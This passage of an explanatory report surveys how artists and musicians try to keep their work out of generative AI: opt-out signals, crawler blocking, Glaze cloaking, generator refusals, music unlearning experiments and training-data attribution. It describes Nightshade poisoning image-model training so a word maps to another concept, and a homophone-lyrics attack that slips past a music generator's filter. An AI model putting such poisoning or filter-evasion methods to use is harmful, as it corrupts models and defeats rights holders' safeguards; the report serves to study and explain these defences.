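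Blocking crawlers at the network level, as ArtStation and Patreon do, doesn't rely on the crawlers' operators to comply voluntarily. But it works only on crawlers that the blocking service recognises, and it can't block just one use when a company uses the same crawler for several. Google, for example, uses one crawler for both search and AI training. A site that blocks it disappears from Google's search results, and few artists can give up that visibility. To stay in search and refuse training, the site has to use a special entry in robots.txt and trust Google to respect it.

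2026 figures show that even professional publishers still opt out inconsistently. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news industry standards body IPTC, covers about 500 publishers' websites. About half blocked none of the 63 AI crawlers tracked. Of the sites that blocked OpenAI's training crawler, only 4% also had a separate file for opting out under European law. Individual artists are unlikely to do better, since most have no technical staff.

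A study for the European Commission also found existing opt-outs fragmented and often ineffective. It supports a European registry based on digital fingerprints, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. A fingerprint is a code calculated from the picture, so it stays the same if someone renames the file or converts it to another format, and can also match near-identical copies. Fingerprints would therefore identify the reposts of the fishing boats, which lack the illustrator's name and tags. But the registry would not decide who owns a picture, so it could not settle a dispute between the illustrator and a poster shop. It would also have no effect on drawings by former students, which are different pictures in a similar style.

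### How Glaze misleads a model

Many artists don't want to rely on developers' cooperation. Of the 203 artists Liu and colleagues surveyed, 169 had done something to protect themselves from AI, and 71% of those had used Glaze. This free program adds a cloak to a picture, a small change that is hard for people to see but misleads a model trained on the picture. Shan, Cryan and colleagues designed it at the University of Chicago with help from professional artists, and described it in *Glaze* (2023).

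Glaze is mainly a defence against fine-tuning, which is how Lykon copied Rutkowski's style. It works in three steps:

1. It chooses a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own. For ink drawings, this might be oil painting with thick brushstrokes.
2. It uses an image generator to make a version of the drawing in the target style, with the same boats in the same places.
3. It searches for a cloak that makes the original drawing resemble this second version to a model, while people still see the original.

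The search minimises

$$\lVert \Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(\Omega(x,T)) \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha \max(\text{LPIPS}(\delta) - p,\; 0)$$

Here *x* is the drawing, δ is the cloak and Ω(*x*, *T*) is the version of the drawing in the target style *T*. Φ is the part of an image generator that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its features. The first term is small when the cloaked drawing has nearly the same features as the version in the target style. LPIPS estimates how noticeable the cloak is to people. The second term is zero until that estimate exceeds the limit *p*, and then it grows. The number α sets how heavily the second term counts.

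Shan and colleagues use a second version of the drawing because they found that earlier cloaks failed by trying to change everything about a picture at once. Suppose Φ produced only two numbers, one for the subject and one for the linework. The drawing of fishing boats might be 8 and 9, and the version in oils 8 and 2. Since the subject is the same in both, the cloak can use the entire visible change to move the second number from 9 towards 2. If it gets to 4, a model fine-tuned on the drawing learns to draw boats with linework somewhere between ink and oils, which is no use to an imitator who wants the illustrator's style.

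Cloaking one picture took about a minute on a graphics card and seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

### How well it worked in the original tests

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on the work of four living artists, who each contributed 26 to 34 unpublished pieces, and of 195 historical painters. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on most of an artist's works, generated imitations and showed these to other artists next to the originals. These participants rated how successfully Glaze had protected the style on a five-level scale. The result is the share of participants who chose one of the top two levels.

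For the living artists, that share was 94.3% when the works had cloaks and 4.6% when they didn't. For the historical painters, it was 93.3% and 4.2%. These results are for *p* = 0.05. More than 92% of the artists surveyed also said the cloaks were faint enough not to spoil the value of the art.

Participants may have wanted the tool to succeed, since many came from professional networks that had helped to promote the study and 88% said they would like to use it, but that can hardly explain a difference of almost 90 percentage points. The measure also counts a bad imitation as a success for the tool, which seems reasonable because an imitator wouldn't want one either.

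Most artists already have uncloaked work online. Shan and colleagues therefore ran a test in which only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked, and 87.2% of participants still rated the protection as successful. The illustrator could reach that proportion by adding 100 cloaked drawings to the 300 old ones. However, 20 works are enough for fine-tuning, so an imitator can avoid the cloaks completely by using only old drawings.

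### Nightshade

The same group at the University of Chicago later released Nightshade, which is meant to damage models whose developers ignore opt-outs. It changes what a model associates with a word, whereas Glaze affects how the model represents an artist's style.

Nightshade starts with an ordinary picture and caption, such as a photograph of a dog labelled "dog". It then changes the picture in a way that people can barely see, so that its features resemble those of a cat. A model that trains on the picture learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of cats. If the model trains on enough such pictures, a user who asks for a dog gets something like a cat.

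Altering images can work even against training sets with billions of images, because any one word appears with only a small share of them. In the original study, fewer than 100 altered images were enough to corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's output for a prompt. The damage also spread to related words, and attacks on many different words made the model worse in general.

Nightshade helps an individual artist less than these numbers suggest, because it doesn't hide the artist's style and affects only models later trained on the altered pictures. Its main purpose is to make it risky to collect pictures without permission, so that developers have a reason to ask.

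### Studies that undid the protection

In 2024, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* reported that Glaze and two similar tools gave much less protection than their developers had found. Imitators with no special expertise could weaken the cloaks with widely available image software and then copy the artist's style. In 2025, another group presented LightShed, which recognised pictures altered by Nightshade almost every time and could remove much of the change. It also worked to some extent on other tools, including Glaze.

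Glaze's developers had warned artists that the tool might not withstand future attacks, and they responded to the first study with an update that made the cloaks harder to remove. After LightShed, Shan defended such tools as a deterrent, arguing that each obstacle gives companies a little more reason to work with artists instead.

The deterrence argument is stronger when applied to large companies than to people like Lykon. A company that collects billions of pictures may not want to check and clean them all, and removing a protection that an artist added on purpose would look bad in court or in the press. But someone who wants to copy one illustrator needs to clean only 20 drawings.

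An artist can cloak new work with the latest version of Glaze, but pictures that other people have already saved keep the old cloak, and an imitator can store them until there is a better way to remove it. Shan and colleagues reported that more than 85% of participants still rated Glaze as successful against the countermeasures tested, but the researchers could only test those they knew about in 2023. Glaze is still worth using for artists who have to publish anyway, as long as it doesn't lead them to post work they would otherwise have kept private.

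### Generators that refuse

A company can also make its image generator refuse to imitate an artist, which is a form of output suppression. DeviantArt offered an early version in DreamUp, the image generator it launched in 2022. Artists could fill out a form to add their names, aliases and the titles of their works to a list of blocked prompts, according to *Creatives Fight Back*. Users who posted DreamUp images on DeviantArt also had to credit the artists who had influenced them.

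DreamUp was an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion with these rules added. Anyone could download the same model and type the same name without the list.

OpenAI went further and made the refusal a general rule. When it introduced DALL-E 3 in 2023, it said the system would decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, without each artist having to ask. It announced a similar refusal for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025 but continued to allow the styles of studios. People soon posted huge numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) cites the episode as evidence that imitating well-known artists and studios is a popular use of these systems, although the debate about consent has mostly concerned training.

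A rule about individual artists is hard to apply when an artist works in a shared style. In October 2026, *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (May, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had put the names of real cartoonists on imitation *New Yorker* cartoons. One showed Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among the clouds, with cartoonist Brendan Loper's signature in the corner. A filter that looks for artists' names in prompts can't block a request that asks only for a *New Yorker* cartoon. The model was presumably trained on many signed cartoons and learned to reproduce signatures as part of the style.

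An imitation that includes the cartoonist's signature may be worse for them than ordinary imitation, since it suggests that they drew the picture. A company could reduce the problem by checking prompts for names and finished pictures for signatures, but it would still miss an unsigned picture in the same style.

Refusals have one clear advantage. A company can introduce them in a day for a model it has already trained, and they apply to everyone who uses the service, although the company can withdraw them just as quickly.

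### Which models can each attempt affect?

An artist who wants to choose among these options needs to know whether they affect models that companies already offer, models that companies have yet to train, and copies that people have downloaded:

| Attempt | Existing models | Future models | Downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text encoder, as in Stable Diffusion 2 | No | Can weaken a name by accident | No |
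| Registry or web tag | No | Yes, if the developer checks and obeys it | No |
| Blocking crawlers | No | Yes, for pictures that developers can't get elsewhere | No |
| Glaze | Only if someone fine-tunes them on cloaked works | Yes, unless someone removes the cloaks | Only if someone fine-tunes them on cloaked works |
| Nightshade | Only if the developer trains them further | Yes, if enough altered pictures get past the developer's checks | Only if someone trains them further |
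| Refusal or blocked name | Yes, on that service | Yes, while the company keeps the rule | No |

For the 300 drawings already online, a refusal is the only one of these options that can have an immediate effect, and only on services that offer one. For new drawings, the illustrator can combine several options. A host that blocks crawlers makes collection harder, a registry entry or tag shows developers that the illustrator objects, and Glaze may spoil the copies that someone collects anyway.

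Some artists have decided to show less of their work instead. This keeps new pictures out of training sets but also hides them from potential clients. More than 95% of the artists in Shan and colleagues' survey posted their work online, and 53% of those had already reduced or removed it, or expected to. Over half of that group thought doing so would significantly affect their careers.

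## Can a music model unlearn a song, a catalogue or a voice?

Companies that license recordings for AI training sometimes promise to remove them from the model if the musician later changes their mind, which goes further than a registry or a blocked name. Published research doesn't show that anyone can do this with a finished music generator. The closest a large company has come is to replace its models. In September 2026, the music company Suno launched new generators, which it says it trained from scratch on different data, and said it would retire the old ones.

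### What companies promise

In *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, Houghton (2026) quotes the usual pitch as "we can always take it back out later". Chris Castle of the website MusicTechPolicy launched the Machine Unlearning Research Hub in response. It collects research and policy papers so musicians can check such claims before they sign a licence.

Some companies sell unlearning as a product. In *Machine Unlearning/Making AI Forget*, Luria (2025) told a World Intellectual Property Organization meeting that the company Hirundo could remove data from trained models for a fraction of the cost of retraining, without "collateral damage". The talk's outline contains no test results and isn't specifically about music. Luria also rejected output filters, but the same objection applies to any unlearning product that only changes the outputs.

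The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* includes an introduction by the Hub's makers, who compare training to baking a cake because nobody can take the eggs out afterwards. They accept that some methods reduce a model's reliance on particular recordings. But they write that no widely accepted method can guarantee the removal of everything the largest music models learned from one recording or artist.

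The cake comparison fits a model trained on everything together. It fits less well if a company keeps each artist's contribution in a separate LoRA, as in Sony's design for images, and a company can always train a new model without an artist's recordings. The Hub's makers therefore suggest questions to ask before licensing, such as whether the company will keep the recordings in a separate training set, whether anyone independent has tested the removal, and who pays for it.

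Opt-out terms can be much narrower than advertised. TuneCore, which distributes music for independent artists, lets them leave its AI licensing programme at any time. According to its *AI & Data Protection Program 2.0*, TuneCore will then tell the AI company to "stop future participation" of their music. That may keep a song out of the next model, but it doesn't commit anyone to changing a model already trained on it.

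### A recording, a song and a voice

If a company removes a singer's recording of their own song from its training data, the model can still learn the melody and words from other people's covers. If the company removes the covers too, the model can still learn something close to the singer's voice from similar singers. The rights may also have different owners. The Trichordist points out that a record label can own a recording without owning the performer's rights in their voice and identity.

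It is harder to say what a model has copied in music than in pictures. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, note that musical similarity involves melody, harmony, rhythm and timbre (the quality of a sound that distinguishes one voice or instrument from another), and that none of these is enough on its own. A cover can keep the melody but change the timbre, while an imitator can copy the timbre but change the melody. They also describe the folk musician Murphy Campbell, who in January 2026 found AI-generated covers of her performances on Spotify. Someone had made them from her YouTube videos and uploaded them under her name. If that person gave the videos directly to a generator, removing her music from its training data would not have prevented the covers.

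*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes another way around a filter, an attack in which users replace a song's lyrics with words that sound alike. The filter doesn't detect the new words, but the model can still reproduce the song because it has linked those sounds to music it memorised. Few developers measure how much their models memorise. In July 2026, GEMA, a German music rights society, won a case against Suno over memorised works, though the judgment isn't final.

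A voice can be a target for unlearning even if the model never trained on it, because many speech generators can copy a voice from a short sample supplied by the user. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), the first study of unlearning for such systems, therefore defines success as the model reading the text in a different voice when given a sample of the protected one. Raising the pitch isn't enough, because the user could lower it again.

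*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes a method that weakens the features that identify a speaker while the model is generating speech. The method needs no retraining and also worked for people whose voices were not in the training data. The model had nothing of theirs to unlearn in the original sense, so retraining it without their recordings would have left it just as able to copy them. These people need output suppression, which this method provides. Both studies concern speech, so they don't show how well the methods would protect a singer.

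### Testing removal on a music generator

Kim, Kim and colleagues (*No Encore*, 2025) carried out the first unlearning experiments on a text-to-music generator. They tried to make the small version of MusicGen, trained on 20,000 hours of licensed music, unlearn roughly 500 tracks from Pond5, a stock music library. One method, gradient ascent, raised the model's error on those tracks. The other, random labelling, trained the model to connect each track's description with a random target.

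They measured the results with Fréchet audio distance, the equivalent of FID for sound, where a lower score again means a closer match to real examples:

| Music | Original model | Gradient ascent | Random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond5 tracks to forget | 3.33 | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| MusicCaps, to check other abilities | 4.91 | 9.46 | 9.93 |

Successful unlearning would have increased the distance for the tracks the model was meant to forget and left it unchanged for other music. The distance rose by only 16% for the tracks to be forgotten and roughly doubled for the rest. After gradient ascent, the music matched the Pond5 descriptions as well as before. Kim and colleagues conclude that these methods are not effective when applied directly to music generators.

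These were preliminary tests of two crude methods, and the better methods developed for images might do less damage. MusicGen had never trained on MusicCaps, so the second row measures how well the model handles unfamiliar music, not whether it kept the rest of its training. The tests also didn't include a retrained model for comparison.

### Finding the recordings behind a song

Other researchers use unlearning to find out which recordings influenced a generated song. In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025) made a diffusion model unlearn one piece of music and measured which training tracks it then handled worse, as Wang and colleagues had done with images. The model had been trained on 115,000 tracks, or about 4,356 hours of music. Sony AI's *Protecting Creators' Rights in the Age of AI* introduces this work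 as part of research into how AI can "unlearn what doesn't belong to it", a description that readers could easily take to mean that recordings are being removed from a model.

To check the method, the researchers unlearned 40 training tracks one at a time. Each track should have come first in its own ranking, but they initially averaged about 6,616th. The model fills out short tracks with silence, so it had largely unlearned silence. When the researchers left the silence out of the unlearning step, the average position was 1.0.

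This shows that the method can identify a track the model has just unlearned. It is weaker evidence about new songs, because nobody knew the true sources of the 16 generated pieces. Each analysis took about 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor and another five hours on eight of them.

Retraining gives a better test. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, fine-tuned two sizes each of MusicGen and another generator, InspireMusic, on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. They generated 480 pieces with each model, scored the influence of every segment on every piece, and split each score into three parts:

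$$\text{score} = \text{global} + \text{group} + \text{specific}$$

The global part is a segment's average score over all pieces. The group part is the extra influence it has on a cluster of pieces that depend on similar segments, and the specific part is the rest. Suppose a segment scores 3 for one song, but averages 2 over all songs and 2.5 over the song's cluster. The three parts are then 2, 0.5 and 0.5. A royalty based on the full score would mostly reward the segment's influence on everything the model makes. Depending on the model and scoring method, the global part accounted for between 1% and 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 0.2% by chance.

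For each part, they then deleted the 3,000 highest-scoring segments, a tenth of the set, and fine-tuned the original model again. The deletions affected the intended pieces only slightly more than others. When they deleted the segments most specific to one prompt, the average probability the new model gave each small unit of sound in the intended pieces fell only about 0.3% to 2.3% more than for similar pieces. The original models had already learned from other music, which the deletions didn't include. The clusters also had little to do with genre, so a company couldn't rely on genre labels to find the recordings behind what the model treats as a style.

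Attribution scores are an unreliable basis for payments. In *ARIA*, Han and colleagues found that some methods return nearly the same tracks whatever song they analyse. On a piano model with available retraining results, the best of four methods had a correlation of only 0.32 with those results. The industry has begun to use attribution anyway. The Swedish rights society STIM chose Sureel as its preferred provider for a collective AI licence, and Warner Music Group later bought the company, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*.

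A company can avoid some of this guesswork by logging its sources. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, built a generator called MixAudio that takes recordings instead of text as prompts and keeps a log of them. Swapping the recording meant to set the timbre changed the timbre but not the harmony, and swapping the accompanying music did the reverse. Their software also flagged 59 of 994 generated parts as possible copies of training music, and listeners confirmed one significant copy, whose owner was not in the log. The log shows which recordings a user supplied, but it can't be used to credit a musician whose work influenced the model only through training.

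### What musicians asked for

In June 2026, *The Atlantic* released a tool for searching a dataset of more than 21 million tracks used to train AI. Paste's *Artists speak out against their catalogs being used to train AI* reports that the singer SZA found 238 of her songs in it and was certain that some were unreleased. She said that nothing could make this acceptable to her and that artists had no legal protection. The producer Kenny Beats accused people at Suno of stealing from struggling musicians. In the statements Paste quotes, neither asked for a model to unlearn their songs.

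The American Federation of Musicians, a union, wants performers to be able to approve or refuse AI uses of their work, receive credit and share the money. It addresses these demands to the record labels because they sign the licences. In June it sued Universal and Warner for allegedly licensing music to Suno and its competitor Udio. A musician could therefore object to a fully licensed model because only the label had agreed to the licence.

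### Did the licensing deals replace the old models?

Suno and Warner settled a copyright lawsuit in November 2025. In their press release, they promised licensed models in 2026 and said "the current models will be deprecated" (Music Business Worldwide, *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*). Suno launched its v6 models on September 9, 2026. In *Introducing v6*, Shulman (2026), Suno's chief executive, wrote that "we will retire our previous models" as v6 became available.

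Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said this would happen the same day. He also said that v6 "was trained entirely from scratch" on different data, with none from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026). He told Axios that the new data combined licensed Warner music with user data (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). Suno was also adding music from BMG and from artists who distribute through Believe and TuneCore.

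Udio has similar plans, but the evidence that it has replaced its old model is weaker. Universal Music Group and Udio (2025) announced a settlement and a new licensed platform in October 2025. The existing product would stay available until the launch, with filters and other restrictions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025) reports a November deal with Warner for models "trained on licensed and authorized music". TuneCore expects the new service later in 2026, according to its undated page *AI & Data Protection Program*. These announcements show that Udio plans to train new models, but not that it has withdrawn the old one.

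### How close is replacement to exact unlearning?

Retraining without the unwanted data is the standard for exact unlearning, and Suno's replacement comes closest among these commercial examples. If v6 started from random weights and used no Universal recordings, it learned nothing directly from them. Suno runs its models on its own service, so when it retires one, every user loses access. Stability AI could not do the same with Stable Diffusion 1.5 because people had already downloaded it.

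The weakest point is the "user data", which Suno says means preferences. It generates two versions of each song and records which one the user likes better. But its terms of service also let it train on whatever users upload and on the songs its models generate. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, a description of its training data, lists user content, synthetic data and more than 100 million audio files. The disclosure has no date and names no model version, so it doesn't establish what v6 was trained on.

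The distinction matters because songs generated by the old models reflect the recordings those models learned from. If v6 trained on such songs, it learned from Universal's catalogue indirectly, much as an image generator can learn a painter's style from imitators. Users' preferences carry far less information about any one recording, but they still depend somewhat on the old data, because users were choosing between songs that a model trained without those recordings would not have made.

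Licensed music can reintroduce some of what Suno left out. Warner decides which recordings to provide, and a Warner artist's cover of a song first recorded for Universal would teach v6 the same melody. Along with using new training data, Suno still suppresses output by blocking prompts that ask for a known artist or song. Retiring a model does not by itself delete its weights, the recordings it trained on or the songs people have already made with it.

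An individual musician can't make a company replace its models like this. Suno changed its models after deals with large rights holders. Most of the evidence about the models' training data comes from Suno.

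## Can an artist who works with a model remove the model's own look?

Some artists use image generators in their own work and want pictures that show neither the model's own look nor another artist's style. Careful prompts can weaken both. Fine-tuning the model on the artist's own pictures weakens them further, but some of what the model learned earlier is usually still visible. Training a new model on images the artist chooses avoids this, but few artists have enough images to train a model that can draw anything they ask for.

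### Where the default look comes from

If the illustrator asks a generator for "a harbour at dusk" without specifying a style, the model fills in the colours, lighting and composition with whatever its training made likely. Disley (2026), in *Spot the Pipeline*, calls the resulting visual tendencies a tool's "house style". Disley showed 25 pictures made from plain prompts to 15 experienced users and asked them which of five generators had made each one.

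Participants identified the correct model 30.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They recognised FLUX.1-schnell in 48% of cases and Z-Image Turbo in 45%, but three versions of Stable Diffusion in only 12% to 24%. The study was small, and half of the people who started it didn't finish. Participants may have noticed flaws or sharpness instead of style. Software can probably do better, since *Guess the Unified Model* (2026) found that pictures from another class of generators have consistent traits that reveal which model made them.

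Part of the default look comes from the choice of training pictures. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images that LAION had chosen with its Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores how attractive a picture is. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, ran this program on 81,444 artworks from WikiArt:

| Works | Median score | Works scoring 6.5 or more |
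|---|---|---|
| Edouard Cortès | 7.09 | 208 of 214 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 6.94 | 168 of 170 |
| Pablo Picasso | 5.51 | 1 of 762 |
| Andy Warhol | 5.22 | 0 of 107 |
| Salvador Dalí | 5.17 | 0 of 479 |
| All abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0 of 4,968 |

The effect of the filter depends on the score a developer requires. LAION's largest set required only 4.5, which more than half of the abstract paintings would pass, and contained about 1.2 billion images. The strictest required 6.5 and contained about 625,000 images. Researchers often use the strictest set for fine-tuning, which pushes a model further towards pictures like the atmospheric Paris street scenes that Cortès and Blanchard painted. That set also drew heavily on websites where independent artists show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and Redbubble. The people whose ratings trained the predictor were mostly English-speaking photographers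 and Western AI enthusiasts.

Krea, a company that makes image generators for creative work, avoids relying on such scores. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues point out that a filter may reject a blurry picture even if the artist wanted the blur. They also found that even a small proportion of AI-generated images in the training data skews a model's output. One model's look can therefore pass to the next through AI-generated pictures that people post online.

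Developers usually tune a model further on pictures that people prefer, and averaging many people's preferences can favour a compromise. Suppose half the raters give a harsh ink drawing 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 3, while a soft watercolour gets the opposite scores. Both average 6. A picture in between that everyone rates 7 scores higher, although it is nobody's favourite. According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of Krea's earlier work, mixing different tastes produced simple symmetrical compositions and softened textures. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) argues that people who use such models may gradually adopt the same taste.

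Guidance can then exaggerate the result. Users of Stable Diffusion can turn guidance down, but that is harder in a model such as FLUX.1 Krea, which Black Forest Labs trained with guidance distillation. This technique teaches a model to make the amplified prediction directly, so part of the effect is in the weights.

### Why imitation signatures appear

Many painters sign their work in a lower corner. When noise hides such a painting during training, the model's prediction is more accurate if it includes a few thin marks in that corner. Because the names differ, the model mostly learns what a signature looks like, not how to write a particular one. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) confirmed that models reproduce patterns that recur in their training pictures even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

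An illegible signature in the corner of a generated harbour scene therefore shows that the model trained on signed pictures, but it is poor evidence that the model copied one painting and garbled the name. A legible name is much better evidence that the model learned from that person's work, as with the cartoonists whose signatures ChatGPT added to imitation *New Yorker* cartoons.

Naming an artist in a prompt can also add writing to the picture. In *Beyond Starry Night*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four generators 1,000 plain scene descriptions with the name of Qi Baishi, a Chinese ink painter. About 23% of the pictures contained a calligraphic inscription that nobody had requested.

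An artist can paint out a false signature, but this fixes only that picture. The artist's own training images can also cause false signatures, so it makes sense to remove signatures and dates from them before fine-tuning.

### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out names, genres and styles | The prompt | Everything the model has learned |
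| Steering away from a look | Each picture, while the system generates it | Everything the model has learned |
| Fine-tuning on one's own work | The weights, or an add-on to them | Part of what the base model learned |
| Training from scratch on chosen images | The whole model | Whatever the chosen images have in common |

### Leaving names and styles out of the prompt

Leaving out artists' names avoids some obvious borrowing. When Xing and colleagues added Van Gogh's name to 1,000 plain scene descriptions, about 55% of the pictures had a swirling sky like the one in *The Starry Night*, and about 17% had cypresses. Three people checked each picture, and a feature counted only if at least two of them saw it.

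The artist Lue Mamot applied a much stricter rule. According to Mamot's *Statement: On The Interpretation Of Learning* (2023), written for an exhibition, the prompts included no artists' names, titles of artworks, genres, styles, or names of art platforms or technologies. Mamot also used no images as prompts and didn't retouch or combine the results. For the series *COSMOGONY 823946*, Mamot asked for the pyramids of Giza in very broad, non-visual terms. For another series, *ROOM 713293*, the prompt contained many contradictory words, and the system repeatedly added noise to the picture and rebuilt it.

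The rule keeps Mamot from asking for anyone's style, but it doesn't remove any style from the model. Mamot used models that other people had trained, and those models had learned to depict a pyramid or a room from existing pictures. Mamot also writes that for a third work, *LOOP 4723XX*, "human and machine were attuned in advance" to commercial erotic images. If this means fine-tuning, those images influenced the weights even though no image served as a prompt.

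*The Silent Brush* (2026) proposes a way to test for styles that appear unasked. Its protocol, Art Arena, has three stages:

1. **Entry Trials** name a style in the prompt to find out whether the model has learned it.
2. **Motif Duels** combine styles under controlled prompts to see how they interact.
3. **The Influence Ledger** ranks styles by how likely they are to reappear when the prompt mentions none.

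Mamot's rule forbids the kind of prompt used in the first stage, but the third stage covers prompts like Mamot's. If a style reappears there, the rule wouldn't have kept it out. Nobody has reported running this test on Mamot's models and prompts, so it is unclear which styles, if any, affected these works. Even a high rank wouldn't prove that one artist's own paintings were responsible.

*The Prompt Artists* (2023) reports that some artists check whether their pictures are new by searching for similar images. This can catch a near-copy but is much less useful for finding a borrowed style in a new composition. The underlying difficulty, according to artists interviewed for *From Style Replication to Style Exploration* (2026), is that AI images mix countless sources that the user never sees.

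### Steering away from a look

Many generators accept a negative prompt, a description of what the picture should not contain. In the guidance formula, it replaces the empty prompt:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, n)$$

Here *c* is the encoded prompt, *n* is the encoded negative prompt and *w* is the strength of guidance. Suppose one number in the model's prediction is 0.5 for "a harbour at dusk" and 0.4 for an empty prompt. With *w* = 4, the result is 5 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.4 = 0.9. If the illustrator adds the negative prompt "glossy, oversaturated" and the number for those words is 0.7, the result is 5 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.7 = −0.3, which moves the picture away from the glossy look.

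Atelier, a system by Xing and colleagues, plans a picture in an artist's style. It lists clichés to avoid, such as a Van Gogh sky over an underground station, and gives them to the generator as a negative prompt. If the generator doesn't accept negative prompts, Atelier uses the ordinary prompt to tell it what to avoid. It then checks the results and tries again. Xing and colleagues report far fewer clichés than with simpler ways of expanding a prompt, but Atelier also retrieves examples of the artist's work, so negative prompts account for only part of the reduction.

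A default look is harder to describe than a swirling sky. The illustrator can exclude glossy surfaces but may have no word for the way a model arranges every scene. Steering also works only if the model has learned what the words mean, so Lee and colleagues keep some undesirable images in Krea's training data, as long as the captions describe them accurately. Even when steering succeeds, the picture moves towards something else the model has learned, which may be another artist's style.

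### Fine-tuning on one's own work

The Swiss painter Hans Furer and the computer scientist Bernhard Egger tried to replace a model's style with Furer's. They divided about 50 years of his paintings into five periods of 131 to 201 works each (Egger and Furer, 2026, *AI-Experiment*). They then used DreamBooth to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 separately on each period, producing ten models.

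Egger and Furer removed DreamBooth's usual safeguard for the model's general abilities because it kept pulling the pictures back towards the original model's style. They also raised the maximum number of training steps from 800 to 10,000. The models adopted Furer's style better but lost the ability to follow a text prompt. Egger and Furer welcomed the loss because they didn't want a prompt to influence the pictures, but it would be a serious drawback for an illustrator who needs fishing boats on the left and a lighthouse on the right.

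Each model generated 100 pictures. Egger and Furer chose one for each period, and Furer copied these five by hand in acrylic paint. The generated pictures contained garbled text, signatures and dates. For the more abstract paintings of the 1990s, Stable Diffusion 2.1 also filled the backgrounds with patterns, although Furer's own backgrounds were often calm. Version 1.5 did this much less, which suggests that the patterns came from the base model. But version 2.1 produced better results for the 1980s, when Furer painted many faces and bodies. Egger and Furer judged all this by eye and took no measurements.

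A model's habits can be hard to tell from the artist's own. Furer said one picture lacked the white border he usually leaves, which showed that the model didn't understand his work. But a second look at the training images turned up paintings without the border.

Furer also came to like the crowded backgrounds and experimented with them in later paintings. *The Prompt Artists* describes other artists who turn a model's glitches into styles of their own. But artists interviewed for *From Style Replication to Style Exploration* worried that AI references could weaken their independent thinking, and one said they almost never used AI to develop their own style.

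Using a model that someone else has fine-tuned is less promising. Disley's study included two popular community versions of Stable Diffusion, JuggernautXL and RealisticVision. Participants mistook RealisticVision's pictures for JuggernautXL's 28% of the time and identified them correctly only 12% of the time. A community model may still be faster or more reliable, but its pictures won't necessarily look different from another model's.

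The choice of base model may matter more. Krea offers RAW, a pretrained version of Krea 2 without distillation, for fine-tuning and describes it as diverse and easy to adapt. This should make it easier to replace the model's look by training on an artist's own pictures, though the description is Krea's own.

### Training a model from scratch

Some artists choose all the training data themselves. Starostka, Vitasovic and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Attribution*, list several artworks made this way:

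- **Anna Ridler's *Mosaic Virus* (2018)** is a video loop from a model that learned from Ridler's own photographs.
- **Sougwen Chung's *Drawing Operations* (2015)** uses a record of Chung's drawing gestures to control a robotic arm.
- **Holly Herndon's *Holly+* (2021)** turns other sounds into Herndon's voice, using a model made from Herndon's recordings.

By contrast, Memo Akten's *Deep Meditations* (2018) used pictures collected from Flickr, and the group Obvious used 15,000 portraits from WikiArt for *Edmond de Belamy* (2018). Starostka and colleagues recorded what the artists disclosed but didn't check it. They also didn't record whether each model started from random weights. This matters because an artist who fine-tunes a model on only their own pictures can still inherit a look from the base model.

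Ridler, Chung and Herndon each needed a model for one purpose, but a general image generator would need far more than the illustrator's 300 drawings. Public-domain images could supply the rest. The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, for example, has published nearly 250,000, which Taylor and colleagues used in their study. Only 865 of those came from its department of modern and contemporary art, while more than 37,000 came from European sculpture and decorative arts. A model trained on the whole collection would use little work by living illustrators, but its default look would reflect the museum's holdings.

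New models can also develop unwanted visual traits. While training Krea 2 from scratch, Lee and colleagues noticed that it tended to produce flat backgrounds and odd borders, and they had to find and remove the training images that caused this. The illustrator could more cheaply fine-tune a model trained almost without art, such as Blank Canvas, which would bring in far fewer other artists' styles.

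### Artworks about unlearning

Artists have also made unlearning the subject of their work. None of the three projects below removes anything from a finished model.

Erin Gee's video installation *Machine Unlearning* (2020) shows Gee whispering text to the viewer in the style of ASMR videos, which use soft sounds to relax people. The text comes from a small language model that the artist Sofian Audry trained on Emily Brontë's *Wuthering Heights*, a novel in the public domain. Gee starts with the trained model's output, then reads output from earlier and earlier epochs (complete passes through the training text), so the language gradually becomes incoherent.

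The audience hears what the model produced earlier in its training, but the final version is unchanged. Going back to earlier weights, as SISA does, would hardly help to remove Brontë's influence, because Audry's model had already trained on the whole novel by the end of its first epoch. Only the weights from before training would contain nothing of Brontë's.

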